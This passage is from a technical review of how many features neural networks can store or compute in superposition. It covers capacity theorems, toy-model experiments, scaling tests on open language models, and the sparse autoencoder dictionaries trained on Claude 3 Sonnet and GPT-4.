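A layer of width $n$ can compute on the order of $n^2/\log^2 n$ features, which is within one logarithmic factor of the limit. With all constants set to 1 and $n$ = 4,096, the construction gives about 120,000 features and the limit is about 1.4 million.

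The main construction assumes that at most two input features are active at a time. Adler and Shavit extend it to $v$ active features, but this makes the required network larger by a factor of order $v2^v\log m$. For 30 active features, $v2^v$ alone is about 30 billion, so we can learn almost nothing from the construction about layers with dozens of active features. The error-free limit still holds for these layers, because a network that works with up to 30 active features must also work with two.

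### Why another construction stops at $d^{3/2}$

Around the same time, *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) introduced a different way to share neurons. The basic task is to compute the AND of every pair of $m$ features. Each neuron adds up a random subset of the features and subtracts 1, so its output is positive only if at least two of them are on.

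To read the AND of two features, one averages the outputs of all the neurons whose subsets contain both. If both features are on, all of those neurons respond. If only one is on, a neuron responds only when its subset contains another active feature. The subsets are small enough that this is rare, so the average is near 0.

The number of neurons this needs grows only as a power of $\log m$ when the inputs aren't themselves in superposition, but the power in the proof is the eighth. For a million features and an error of 0.5, with the constant set to 1, the formula gives about 5 billion neurons. That is fewer than the 500 billion that one neuron per pair would take, but far more than any real layer has. Results of this kind show how the number of neurons grows with the number of features, but they are a poor guide to how many neurons are needed at any realistic size.

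Unlike the output-channel network, this one gives readings that are only approximately right. If one layer's readings feed the next, the errors can grow exponentially with depth. Hänni and colleagues fix this by adding an error-correction layer after every layer of ANDs. The resulting deep network of width $d$ can compute with about $d^{3/2}$ features at each stage, ignoring logarithmic factors. For $d$ = 4,096, that is about 260,000 features.

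Since $d^{3/2}$ is well below the nearly $d^2$ of the other construction, the two results may seem to conflict. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, trace the difference to what each network passes from one stage to the next. The network of Hänni and colleagues passes on approximate readings. Its AND layer leaves an error of about $d^{-1/2}$, and no linear reading of many more features than dimensions can push its largest error below that scale. The correction layer can repair errors only up to about $d^{1/4}/m^{1/2}$, a tolerance that shrinks as the number of features $m$ grows. For the two layers to work together, the error must be within the tolerance:

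$$d^{-1/2} \lesssim \frac{d^{1/4}}{m^{1/2}}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad m \lesssim d^{3/2}.$$

Adler and Shavit avoid this restriction by rounding after every stage, which removes the error completely instead of keeping it small. In an experiment, Borobia and colleagues stored 65,536 features as random directions in 256 dimensions and switched two of them on. The linear readings had a typical error of 0.088, yet rounding them at one half gave the exact list of active features in at least 95% of trials. With more than two features on, the success rate fell below 95%, but raising the cutoff to 0.6 kept it at 95% or above with up to four on.

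So $d^{3/2}$ describes what one design can guarantee. Borobia and colleagues note that it isn't a limit on networks in general. The second version of their preprint corrects three statements from the first, but this argument uses none of them.

### Readable features that the network doesn't use

With the method of Hänni and colleagues, a single layer of width $d$ can take about $d^{3/2}$ features in superposition and make the AND of every pair readable by a weighted sum. At a width of 4,096, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is about 34 billion readable ANDs, which at first appears to violate the limit of about 1.4 million computed features.

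The two figures are compatible because they leave out different things. Computing the AND of every pair is a single fixed task, so the layer's weights don't have to specify which pairs matter. That information is in the probes, one for each AND, which aren't part of the layer. *The Ball and the Box* (2026), which studies the logical functions that one further layer can read from a stored code, similarly counts only the width of the stored vector and gives every function its own readout unit. If the network itself uses 34 billion ANDs for 34 billion unrelated purposes, its later weights have to contain the information that was in the probes, and the limit applies again.

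Hänni and colleagues prove that an untrained layer with random weights also makes all the pairwise ANDs readable, with high probability, if it is wide enough. They suggest that this could explain why probes on language models can detect arbitrary logical combinations of concepts that the models have no obvious reason to compute. For the same reason, they caution that a model may not use all the features that sparse autoencoders find in it.

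If a feature count includes anything readable by a weighted sum, even an untrained layer has an enormous number of features, nearly all useless. Adler and Shavit's limit is relevant only to features that a network computes separately and then uses, which are also the features a safety case would need to account for.

### What a trillion parameters allow

The parameter limit is easy to apply to a large model. Suppose a model has $10^{12}$ parameters, each parameter contributes one usable bit, and the unknown constant is 1. Solving

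$$m'\log_2 m' = 10^{12}$$

gives about 3 × 10<sup>10</sup>, or 30 billion computed features. Each costs about 35 bits, the amount of information it takes to single out one item among 30 billion.

This is far more useful than an exponential estimate of storage, because a feature has to come either from the input or from a computation in the network. A layer's room for more directions doesn't matter if the network has no parameters left to compute features to fill it.

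The 30 billion figure is still very rough, because it depends on the constant and on which version of the theorem one applies. If each parameter contributed 16 bits instead of one, the ceiling would be about 400 billion. The treatment of errors matters even more. For networks that may deliver their results in any order and get some of them wrong, the proof shows only that each feature needs at least about 0.18 bits, which would permit over 5 trillion features for the same trillion bits. Nobody has built a network that uses so few bits per feature, and the true requirement may well be higher.

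Theorems about memorization give another ceiling in the same units, on how many arbitrary input–output pairs a network can store. Some of the results that Adler and Shavit cite imply that storing $Q$ pairs takes about $Q$ bits of parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors, so a trillion bits would hold very roughly a trillion pairs. A network can't reach both ceilings at once, because bits that store isolated facts aren't available for specifying features.

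Memorization is also a very inefficient way to compute ANDs. There are about 500 billion ways for two of a million features to be on at once, so a network that memorized the right answer for each would need around 500 billion bits. By the counting argument, computing a million ANDs requires only 18.5 million bits.

### How much of the ceiling a trained model uses

Adler and Shavit write that their work establishes the number of parameters as "a good estimator" of how many features a network computes. This claim goes further than their theorems. They prove that a network can't compute many more features than its parameters allow, and that someone who chooses the weights by hand can come close to that limit, but they don't prove that training comes close. A model with a trillion parameters could compute 30 billion features or 30 million, and both would be consistent with their proofs.

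Another limitation is that the theorem is about an architecture that can be set up for every task in a large family, whereas a trained language model computes a single function. Adler and Shavit reply that the architecture could have learned many other functions, and they sketch a way to extend the proof. If the same architecture were trained on every possible reordering of an $r$-word corpus, and each sufficiently different order produced a sufficiently different model, the parameters would need at least order $r\log r$ bits. They don't try to prove that the models would differ enough.

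For large corpora the premise can't be true. Ten trillion words would require about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> bits, with the constant set to 1, but a trillion 16-bit parameters hold only 1.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> bits. Many orders must therefore lead to nearly the same model. A version of the argument might work for smaller corpora, but it would still be an estimate of how many functions the architecture can learn, and a particular model might have learned one that needs few features.

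Both constructions also rely on the simplifying assumptions that features are either true or false and that only a few are active at once. These assumptions may not hold for language models. Hänni and colleagues consider it open whether a significant fraction of the features in real networks are sparse.

Another approach would be to compare a trained model's average interference with the minimum that the Welch bound allows. In tests by Borobia and colleagues, random directions came within 0.05% of this minimum, though they report that researchers have taken closeness to it as a sign that training arranges features efficiently. They also found interference between 0.6% and 20% above the minimum in 40 sets of directions from released models, 24 from sparse autoencoders and 16 from a model's own weights.

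This excess appears to come from something the model learned rather than from fitting an autoencoder. Autoencoders trained on a randomly initialized copy of a small model stayed within 0.7% of the minimum, and below those trained on the real model at all ten layers compared. This comparison covers only one model.

None of these percentages can be converted into a number of features. Borobia and colleagues give the example of a dictionary that lists the same $d$ orthogonal directions several times. Its average interference is exactly at the minimum, but no method can tell a feature from its copies, so the layer can distinguish only $d$ features, however many entries the dictionary has.

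## What small trained networks show, and what has been checked in language models

Theorems set upper limits on what a network could store or compute. To see what training actually produces, researchers need a network whose true features they already know, which in practice means a toy model trained on synthetic data. Elhage and colleagues ran the best-known experiments of this kind, which produced the pentagon of five features. Their larger runs show how the number of stored features depends on the data.

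### How the toy experiments work

Each input is a list $x$ of $m$ numbers, one for each feature. A feature is zero with probability $S$, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The larger networks compress and reconstruct this list in the same way as the five-feature one:

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^TWx + b).$$

The matrix $W$ turns the list into $d$ numbers. Its column $W_i$ is the direction that stores feature $i$, and the network uses the same column to read the feature back. The list $b$ holds one constant per feature. Training minimizes the squared error, weighted by an importance $I_i$ that the experimenter assigns to each feature:

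$$L = \sum_x\sum_i I_i(x_i - x'_i)^2.$$

The weights reflect that some features help a real model's predictions far more than others. In the runs with 20 features and five dimensions, each feature had 0.7 times the weight of the one before, so the last had about a thousandth of the weight of the first.

Elhage and colleagues use the length of a feature's column to decide whether the network represents the feature. A length near 1 means that it does, and a length near 0 means that it does not. They also project all the other columns onto the feature's direction and add up the squared projections. A total of zero means that the feature has a dimension to itself. If the total is 1 or more, some group of other features can produce as strong a reading along that direction as the feature itself.

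Without the ReLU, the network stored the five most important features at every sparsity. With the ReLU, it went through the same progression as the five-feature network, from dedicated dimensions to opposite pairs to tighter arrangements. As sparsity increased, the less important features went into superposition first, and the most important kept their own dimensions until the sparsity was high. The pattern looked the same in runs with 80 features in 20 dimensions.

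### When an extra feature is worth storing

The ReLU matters because of how it treats interference. For the network without it, the loss behaves like

$$\sum_i I_i(1-\|W_i\|^2)^2 + \sum_{i\ne j} I_j(W_j\cdot W_i)^2.$$

The first sum penalizes features that the network fails to store, and the second penalizes interference. When the network has one dimension for two equally important features, ignoring one gives a loss of 1, while storing both as an opposite pair gives a loss of 2, so the network does better without superposition. With a ReLU, an opposite pair causes errors only when both features are active.

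In this case, suppose each feature is active with probability $p$. If the network ignores the second feature, its best option is to output that feature's average value, which gives an expected squared error of $p/3 - p^2/4$. If it stores both features as an opposite pair, each output is off by the smaller of the two values whenever both are active, and the expected total squared error is $p^2/3$. Storing the pair is better when $p$ is below 4/7, or about 57%. If the second feature is only a tenth as important as the first, storing the pair is better only when $p$ is below 16%.

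Elhage and colleagues trained networks on this two-feature case across a wide range of importance and sparsity. The best solution switched abruptly from ignoring the extra feature to storing it. They compare this switch to a phase change in physics. So a slight change in how often a feature occurs can determine whether the network represents it.

### How the number of stored features grows

Elhage and colleagues studied how many features a network stores by training networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. They estimated this number by summing the squared lengths of all the columns, since each stored feature contributes about 1 and each ignored feature about 0.

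The count rose unevenly with sparsity. It stayed at two features per dimension, or about 60 features, over a wide range because opposite pairs worked well. Other groupings appeared at other sparsities, including triangles, tetrahedra, pentagons and an eight-cornered solid called a square antiprism. A layer of 30 dimensions filled entirely with pentagons would hold 75 features, and one filled with square antiprisms would hold 80.

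In these runs, doubling the number of dimensions doubled the number of features stored. The growth was linear, as in the compressed sensing limit for features of a fixed density, rather than exponential, as in the packing formula. The number of available features made no difference, provided it was much larger than the number of dimensions, so a network offered 4,000 features should store about as many as one offered 400. The stored number depends on the width and the sparsity, and can't be used to work out how many features the data contain.

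Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, turned this into a theory of how a network should divide its dimensions. They gave each feature a share,

$$C_i = \frac{(W_i\cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i\cdot W_j)^2},$$

which is 1 for a feature with its own dimension, 1/2 for a member of an opposite pair, and 0 for a feature that the network ignores. They call the share "capacity", although elsewhere the word usually means the largest number of features that a layer could hold. Elhage and colleagues use the same quantity under the name "dimensionality".

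The shares can't add up to more than $d$, so the network should increase the share of whichever feature would reduce the loss most for a given increase. In the simple model that Scherlis and colleagues solved, the most important features get a whole dimension each, less important ones share, and the least important get nothing. Features share more when they are sparser. This allocation explains why one layer can have both dedicated and shared directions, but it doesn't limit the number of features, since thirty dimensions could be split into 60 shares of a half or 3,000 shares of a hundredth.

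### Computing with shared neurons

A second set of experiments tested whether a network can learn to compute in superposition. Elhage and colleagues let features be negative as well as positive and trained a network to output the absolute value of each one. They chose this task because ReLU neurons can do it in an obvious way, with one neuron for a feature's positive values and another for its negative values. This takes two neurons per feature, so 40 neurons are enough for 20 features.

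One experiment used a network with 40 neurons and 100 features, each feature 0.8 times as important as the one before. When the features were dense, each neuron responded to a single feature. When they were sparse enough, the network handled more features than it had neurons. At intermediate sparsities, the neurons for the most important features still tended to respond to a single feature, while others became polysemantic, responding to several.

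The networks also learned a technique that nobody had designed, which Elhage and colleagues call asymmetric superposition. Suppose a neuron receives feature A with weight 2 and feature B with weight −1/2, and passes its output to A's result with weight 1/2 and to B's with weight 2. If B is −1 and A is zero, the neuron's value is 1/2, which gives the correct answer of 1 for B and a small false reading of 0.25 for A. If A is 1 and B is zero, the neuron's value is 2, which gives the correct answer of 1 for A but a false reading of 4 for B. A second neuron strongly suppresses B's result whenever A is positive, which pushes the false reading below zero, and the ReLU then sets it to zero.

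These runs show that gradient descent, the standard training method, can find such solutions without help. They don't measure how much extra computation superposition allows. The researchers increased superposition by making the features sparser, but that also changes the task, so they couldn't compare losses across networks.

### What the experimenter decides in advance

In all of these experiments, the researchers chose the total number of features, how often each one is active and whether they are independent. The results show that superposition can occur and under what conditions, but they can't show how common it is in language models, where nobody knows any of these things.

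The number of features a small network stores is quite sensitive to how often each one occurs. Elhage and colleagues trained a network that stored five equally important features as a pentagon. When they made one feature about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the network dropped it and arranged the other four as two opposite pairs. Making all features rarer lets a network store more of them, but a feature that is rarer than its competitors is also less valuable to store.

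Correlated features complicate the count. If two features always occur together and the network has room for only one, it stores their sum. In a test with three such pairs, the network kept all six features separate when they were active less than about 5% of the time, but merged every pair when they were active 25% to 50% of the time. Each column in a merged pair has a squared length of about 1/2, so adding up squared lengths counts the pair as one feature, even though the experimenter created the data with two.

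How many features a network stores also depends on how it is trained. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, used nearly the same toy network with 1,000 features. They kept the data the same and varied the weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks a network's weights during training. With strong decay, the network stored about as many features as it had dimensions. When they reversed the decay, so that it pushed every column toward length 1, the network stored practically all 1,000 features at widths between 10 and 100.

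Even then, the result depends on what counts as stored. Liu and colleagues set the cutoff for a represented feature at a length of 1/2, and for a strongly represented one at 1. In networks where every feature passed the first cutoff, roughly $d^2/2$ passed the second, or about 300 of the 1,000 features at a width of 25. The remaining features had larger overlaps.

Elhage and colleagues were generally cautious about real networks, but they expected superposition itself to generalize, along with the mixture of pure and polysemantic neurons. They were much less sure about the geometry, which they said seems in some ways "too elegant to be true". Their evidence from real models was mostly that those models resembled the small networks. For example, the strongest activations of a neuron in the absolute-value network tend to come from one main feature and the weaker ones from several others, and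 researchers had seen the same pattern in language models.

Elhage and colleagues also found that a toy network becomes more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples (inputs with small changes chosen to cause errors) as superposition forms. The vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. But adversarial examples also have good explanations that don't involve superposition, and they were hesitant to say how much superposition contributes in practice. This makes it hard to estimate a language model's features per dimension from its vulnerability.

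### Testing whether loss falls with width

The most quantitative check concerns how a model's loss depends on its width. Liu and colleagues used toy data in which some features are far more common than others to derive different predictions for networks with a lot of superposition and for networks with little.

A network with little superposition stores roughly its $d$ most common features and ignores the rest, so its loss is proportional to the total frequency of the ignored features. If the $i$-th most common feature has frequency proportional to $1/i^a$, with $a$ above 1, the loss falls as $1/d^{a-1}$. With strong superposition, a network stores all the features and the loss comes from interference between them. The squared overlap between two directions is typically about $1/d$, so the loss also falls roughly as $1/d$, largely regardless of how common the features are. In toy networks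 with 10,240 features and three different frequency distributions, the fitted exponents for this fall in loss were 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89.

Liu and colleagues then tested this on four families of open-weight language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature. Its direction is the token's row in the language model head, the matrix that converts the final activations into a score for each next token. No token had a row of length zero, and there are far more tokens than dimensions, so the heads are in superposition. The average squared overlap between rows fell roughly as $1/d$, though the data were too noisy for them to fit a line.

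For the loss, they fitted

$$L = \frac{C}{d^{\,a}} + L_0,$$

with the same $C$ and $a$ for all models and a separate constant $L_0$ for each combination of model family and test dataset. The exponent came out at 0.91 ± 0.04. They inferred a similar value, 0.88 ± 0.06, from published results for DeepMind's Chinchilla models. Token frequencies follow a power law with an exponent close to 1, so without superposition the loss should hardly have fallen with width at all. The models clearly fit the strong-superposition prediction better.

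This is decent evidence that interference between tokens limits how well language models predict, but other explanations are possible. Wider models are usually deeper too, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that part of the loss must come from the processing in the layers rather than from the representation. They argue that this part probably shrinks at a similar rate, but they don't know its formula. They also cite an earlier theory in which the same $1/d$ scaling arises because many parameters average out noise, although they think this theory applies mainly to networks with more parameters than necessary.

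The test can't estimate the total number of features, because treating tokens as features fixes that number at the size of the vocabulary. Measuring overlaps more precisely wouldn't help much, because the smallest average squared overlap that the Welch bound allows is nearly the same for any large number of directions. At a width of $d = 4{,}096$, this minimum is 92% of $1/d$ for 50,000 directions and over 99.9% for 50 million. Going from 50 million to 50 billion changes it by less than a hundredth of a percent.

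### Looking for shared and dedicated neurons

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) tested the prediction that some neurons are dedicated to one feature while others are shared between several, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers picked just over 100 features in advance and trained classifiers to detect each one from only a few neurons.

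They found both kinds of neuron. In early layers, no neuron was dedicated to a phrase such as "social security", but a handful of polysemantic neurons together identified it. In middle layers, some neurons seemed to be dedicated to a broad context, such as French text. To check that the model used a neuron of this kind, they ablated it, which means fixing its output so that it no longer carries information. Predictions got worse mainly on the text the neuron responds to.

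Ablation tests whether the model relies on a neuron, while a classifier shows only that the information is present. But the researchers chose the features themselves, so we can't tell from the study how many others exist. Researchers have since largely moved from single neurons to sparse autoencoders, which don't require a list of features in advance.

### Converting token embeddings into a capacity

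Of these checks, only *Representational Capacity*, a June 2026 preprint, produces a large number for specific models. It estimates the tolerance in the packing formula from a model's embedding matrix, which gives each token its initial vector, and then calculates how many directions would fit.

The estimate starts with the cosine similarity between every pair of token embeddings. Most similarities are close to zero, but related tokens, such as "cat" and "cats", form a tail of higher values. The preprint sets the tolerance at the mean plus two standard deviations, as a rough boundary between accidental and meaningful similarity.

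Across dozens of open models, this rule gave two groups, one with tolerances above 0.2 and the other with tolerances below 0.1. In the high-tolerance group, the average similarity was usually well above zero, so the embeddings aren't close to orthogonal. Most of these models are small, and nearly all use the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens. The low-tolerance group contains most of the larger models, and the preprint calculates capacities only for this group.

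It doesn't use the standard formula for random directions, which gives too few. For Llama 2 7B, a Meta model with a width of 4,096 and a tolerance of 0.0645, a version fitted to random vectors allows only 277 directions, while the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. The preprint instead used an optimizer to spread up to 32,000 vectors as far apart as possible in up to 4,096 dimensions, and fitted a new formula to the results:

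$$m \approx d\exp(de^2/1.293),$$

where $e$ is the tolerance. A version with four fitted constants matched the data slightly better, and the published capacities come from that version. For Llama 2 7B it gives about 40 million directions, of which the vocabulary needs about 64,000 for input and output together.

Both versions fit the optimized vectors with average errors of about 8% and 5%. But they give vastly different capacities for real models, because those capacities lie far outside the range of the data. The last column of the table applies the one-constant formula to the same widths and tolerances.

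| Model | Width | Tolerance | Published capacity (four constants) | One-constant formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 2 | 2,560 | 0.055 | 460,000 | 1 million |
| Llama 2 7B | 4,096 | 0.065 | 40 million | 2 billion |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7,168 | 0.059 | 1.2 billion | 2 trillion |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8,192 | 0.044 | 44 million | 2 billion |
| Llama 2 70B | 8,192 | 0.100 | 8 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>31</sup> |
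| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 0.048 | 120 billion | 9 × 10<sup>16</sup> |

The preprint acknowledges that the absolute values are unreliable, because they depend exponentially on the square of the tolerance, and recommends using them to compare models. The comparisons also look doubtful. Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.1 70B have the same width, yet the estimated capacity of Llama 2 70B is almost 200 million times larger. The preprint attributes the Llama 2 figure to some peculiarity of training or architecture, but if such a peculiarity can change the estimate by eight orders of magnitude, differences between other models are hard to interpret.

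The formula also assumes that no pair of directions exceeds the tolerance, but setting the tolerance two standard deviations above the mean similarity always leaves some pairs above it. If the similarities were normally distributed, about 2% of pairs would exceed it, or 12 million pairs in Llama 2 7B. The preprint treats these pairs as related tokens that shouldn't count as interference. That is plausible for "cat" and "cats", but the same rule would label about 2% of pairs as related even in a matrix of random numbers.

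The cosine similarities between random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a standard deviation of 1/64, so the rule would give a tolerance of 0.031, about half that of Llama 2 7B. By this measure, the trained embeddings overlap more than random ones would, so the gap between 277 directions and 32,000 tokens doesn't show that training packs embeddings unusually well. The published formula would also give a capacity of roughly 86,000 for an untrained, random matrix of this width.

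The prediction from toy models is that a model in superposition keeps its directions nearly orthogonal. The token embeddings in the low-tolerance group are consistent with this. Extending the result to features requires assuming that directions in later layers have the same tolerance as the token embeddings. The preprint describes this as a hypothesis and proposes to test it by measuring intermediate layers. Even if the hypothesis holds, the figures are only upper limits on the number of features, and they ignore how many features are active at once.

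## What dictionaries trained on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 counted

Unlike capacity formulas, sparse autoencoders produce lists of latents that researchers can count. The largest well-documented lists come from two 2024 studies, in which Anthropic trained dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI trained one on GPT-4. Both studies report millions of latents, but the researchers set those numbers, so the more useful evidence is which concepts the dictionaries covered and how coverage changed with size.

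### Three dictionaries for one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet

*Scaling Monosemanticity* trained all three of its dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. The residual stream is the running total to which every layer adds its output. Anthropic's researchers chose it because it has fewer dimensions than a layer has neurons, which reduces the compute needed for training, and because they expected to find abstract features in the middle of the model. The dictionaries' training data was text similar to Sonnet's pretraining data, with no images and no conversations in the chat format that Sonnet normally works with.

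| Latents | Dead | Live |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million |

The number of live latents depends less directly than the total on the dictionary sizes the researchers chose. The largest dictionary had eight times as many latents as the middle one, but only a little over four times as many live latents.

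The dead latents are not good evidence that Sonnet was running out of features. Most are probably failures of training. Anthropic's researchers expected better methods to reduce their number, and OpenAI's dictionary had far fewer. Others may just be very rare. A latent was counted as dead if it did not activate on a sample of 10 million tokens, and one that activates once per 100 million tokens would meet that definition about 90% of the time.

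On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The number of active latents depends on how strongly training penalizes activity, so it isn't an independent measurement of $k$, the number of active features in the capacity formulas. Those formulas are more sensitive to $k$ than to any other quantity.

There is good evidence that at least some latents correspond to something Sonnet uses. One latent in the smallest dictionary activates on bugs in Python, C and Scheme, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. When researchers set it to a high value on correct code, Sonnet produced an error message. When they set it to a strongly negative value on faulty code, Sonnet gave the output the code would have produced without the bug.

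The names of latents can still be misleading. The strongest activations of the Golden Gate Bridge latent are almost exclusively on text about the bridge. But *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that strong activations are a small minority, under 10% by the author's reading of Anthropic's chart, and that the median activation is on text unrelated to the bridge. Anthropic's researchers argue that strong activations matter most because they have the largest effect on behavior. That seems right for steering a model, but it is less reassuring for an inventory of features, because the label "Golden Gate Bridge" leaves most of the latent's activity unexplained.

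### The test with London boroughs

To see how complete the dictionaries were, the researchers looked for latents that matched concepts Sonnet clearly knows. They gave the model a short phrase, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded the five latents that activated most strongly on the phrase's last token. Sonnet then wrote an explanation of each latent from examples of text that activated it. A person judged whether any of the explanations specifically named the concept, or part of it, as the most important thing the latent responded to. For Feynman, "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would barely count as a match, and "mid-20th century physicists" would not.

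Sonnet can list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in their largest dictionary. Coverage grew with dictionary size, and they concluded that the model contains many more features than they had found, which larger dictionaries might extract.

The test could have missed a few boroughs for other reasons, since it would not consider a latent ranked sixth or one with a poor explanation. Anthropic's researchers also point out that several latents in combination may represent a concept that has no latent of its own. In their example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together specify New York City. Latents for London, a direction within the city, and something the area is known for could similarly combine to represent a borough.

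So Sonnet may have separate features for the missing 40% of boroughs that the dictionary failed to learn, or it may have no such features. The borough test can't settle this, because it only checks what is in the dictionary. Researchers would need evidence about how Sonnet itself processes a missing borough, such as whether a single direction changes its answers about that borough and nothing else.

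*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* checked whether features in the smallest dictionary also appeared in the largest. It took 22 safety-related latents that Anthropic had published from the smallest dictionary and found counterparts for seven among those published from the largest. The 15 without a match included latents for phishing attacks, betrayal and secretly monitoring someone. It would be worrying if larger dictionaries lost features that smaller ones contained, but this evidence is weak because Anthropic published only selected latents. A commenter was 80% confident that a search of the full dictionary would turn up at least some of the missing ones.

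### How rare a concept can be and still have a latent

Anthropic's researchers also studied which concepts get a latent. They used four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables), with 100 to 200 concepts in each, and counted how often each name occurred in text similar to the training data. They included only concepts whose names are single words with few other meanings, although some ambiguous names, like "lead", remained.

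Common concepts nearly always had a latent and very rare ones nearly always lacked one. The point at which a concept became more than 50% likely to have a latent was similar across the four categories, and it moved to rarer concepts as the dictionaries grew. In each dictionary, this threshold was slightly below

$$f \approx \frac{1}{N},$$

where $f$ is the concept's frequency per token and $N$ is the number of *live* latents. In the smallest dictionary, a concept needed to occur about once per million tokens to have an even chance. In the largest, about once per 12 million was enough. When the researchers multiplied each frequency by the number of live latents, the curves for the three dictionaries roughly coincided.

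This is probably the study's most informative result for estimating feature counts, because it relates a dictionary's size to what it contains. If the same relationship holds at larger sizes, a dictionary would need on the order of a billion live latents to have an even chance of containing one for a concept that occurs once per billion tokens. That is around 80 times as many as the largest dictionary in the study had. If 65% of latents were still dead, it would need nearly three billion in total.

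*Scaling Monosemanticity* speculates that the rule may be connected to Zipf's law, a pattern in many kinds of data where the $n$-th most common item has a frequency proportional to $1/n$. Suppose the $n$-th most common concept has frequency $c/n$, and a dictionary gives one latent to each of the $N$ most common concepts. The rarest concept with a latent then has frequency $c/N$, which matches the observed rule if $c$ is slightly below 1.

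The derivation makes it easier to see what the extrapolation needs.

- Frequencies must keep falling as $1/n$ far beyond the tested range. The three dictionaries cover a factor of about 12 in live latents, and the extrapolation goes another factor of 80 or so. If frequencies beyond the largest dictionary fell as $1/n^{1.5}$, about 230 million live latents would be enough. If they fell as $1/n^{0.8}$, it would take about 3 billion.
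- Each concept must use one latent. Larger dictionaries also split common concepts into several narrower latents, and every latent spent this way is unavailable for a rare concept. Concepts represented by combinations have the opposite effect, since they need no latent of their own.
- Other concepts must behave like elements and vegetables. Nobody can search a corpus for the name of a feature that has no name, and the features that matter most for safety may be of this kind.

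It is also unclear whether the threshold depends on the autoencoder's training data or Sonnet's. A concept that is rare in one was usually rare in the other, so the study doesn't show whether the dictionary failed to learn the concept or Sonnet never had a dedicated feature for it. A commenter on *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* described training an autoencoder only on chess data and getting only chess latents. The underlying model had been fine-tuned on chess, so this isn't a clean test, but it suggests that researchers could find rare features in one subject with a much smaller dictionary by training it on text about that subject. This would help researchers who already know which subject to examine, but it wouldn't help much in finding features they don't know to look for.

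The figure of a billion is the dictionary size at which about half of the concepts of a certain rarity would have a latent. People sometimes treat it as an estimate of how many features Sonnet has, but estimating that total would require knowing how rare a concept can become before the model stops representing it, which the study didn't measure.

Anthropic's researchers wrote that they had no estimate of the number of features and no way to know when they had found them all. They thought it "quite likely that we're orders of magnitude short" of finding them all, even in the one layer they studied. They also thought that finding every feature in all layers with current methods would take more compute than it took to train the model.

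Commenters on *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* made informal estimates of how many features Sonnet has. One assumed that Sonnet was about the size of Llama 70B, with a width of around 8,200, and that the number of things a model can know is proportional to the square of its width, which gives about 67 million features. Dividing the number of parameters by the width gave an estimate of 8.5 million, and dividing a guess at the model's memorized information by 12 bits per feature gave 500 million. These plausible rules of thumb differ by a factor of up to about 60 for a single model, and the guess about Sonnet's size adds further uncertainty. The commenters were also skeptical that scaling up autoencoders would find every feature.

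### The GPT-4 dictionary

Two weeks after Anthropic's study, OpenAI released its own, later published as a conference paper, *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4's residual stream activations for 40 billion tokens. They used a layer five-sixths of the way through the model, where they expected many features that were not yet specialized for predicting the next token.

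Their autoencoder keeps the $k$ strongest latents for each token and sets the rest to zero, which fixes the number of active latents directly instead of penalizing activity. To keep latents from dying, they started each one with the same weights for reading the activations as for writing them back, and added a term to the training objective that used dead latents to reconstruct whatever the others had missed. In tests without such measures, up to 90% of latents died, but in the 16-million-latent dictionary only 7% did.

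That leaves about 15 million live latents, by the same definition Anthropic used. The GPT-4 dictionary is somewhat larger than Anthropic's biggest by live count, although it has less than half as many latents in total. The two dictionaries come from different depths of different models, and researchers chose how large to make each one, so the higher live count doesn't mean that GPT-4 has more features than Sonnet.

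Gao and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the GPT-4 family. With 32 active latents per token, larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error, and adding latents reduced the error more slowly. Larger models plausibly have more features, but their activations might also be harder to reconstruct for other reasons.

To measure how much the dictionary had captured, they replaced GPT-4's activations at that layer with the dictionary's reconstruction and let the rest of the model run. GPT-4's predictions became about as bad as those of a model trained with 10% of its pretraining compute. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), a summary for a general audience, describes this as "roughly 10x less compute".

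The same dictionary scored 98.2% on another common measure, which compares the reconstruction with setting all the activations to zero. Zeroing them ruins the model's predictions so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores high, so Gao and colleagues prefer the comparison with training compute. Neither figure measures the fraction of features the dictionary found. A model's loss falls slowly as compute increases, so a modest rise in loss is equivalent to losing a large share of the compute. The rise could also come from either missing features or inaccurate values for features the dictionary already has.

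Gao and colleagues also tested whether the dictionaries contained features people would expect. For each of 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, including sentiment and language identification, they looked for the single latent that best predicted the answer. Among dictionaries for GPT-2, those with more latents generally gave better predictions. As with the boroughs, the test covers only concepts the researchers thought of, and they note that it relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

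OpenAI wrote that many of the GPT-4 latents activated with no clear pattern, or on text unrelated to the concept they usually seemed to represent, so those latents were not usable as descriptions. On the same page, OpenAI suggested that a full map of a frontier model might need billions or trillions of features, but it did not derive either number.

### Dictionaries since 2024

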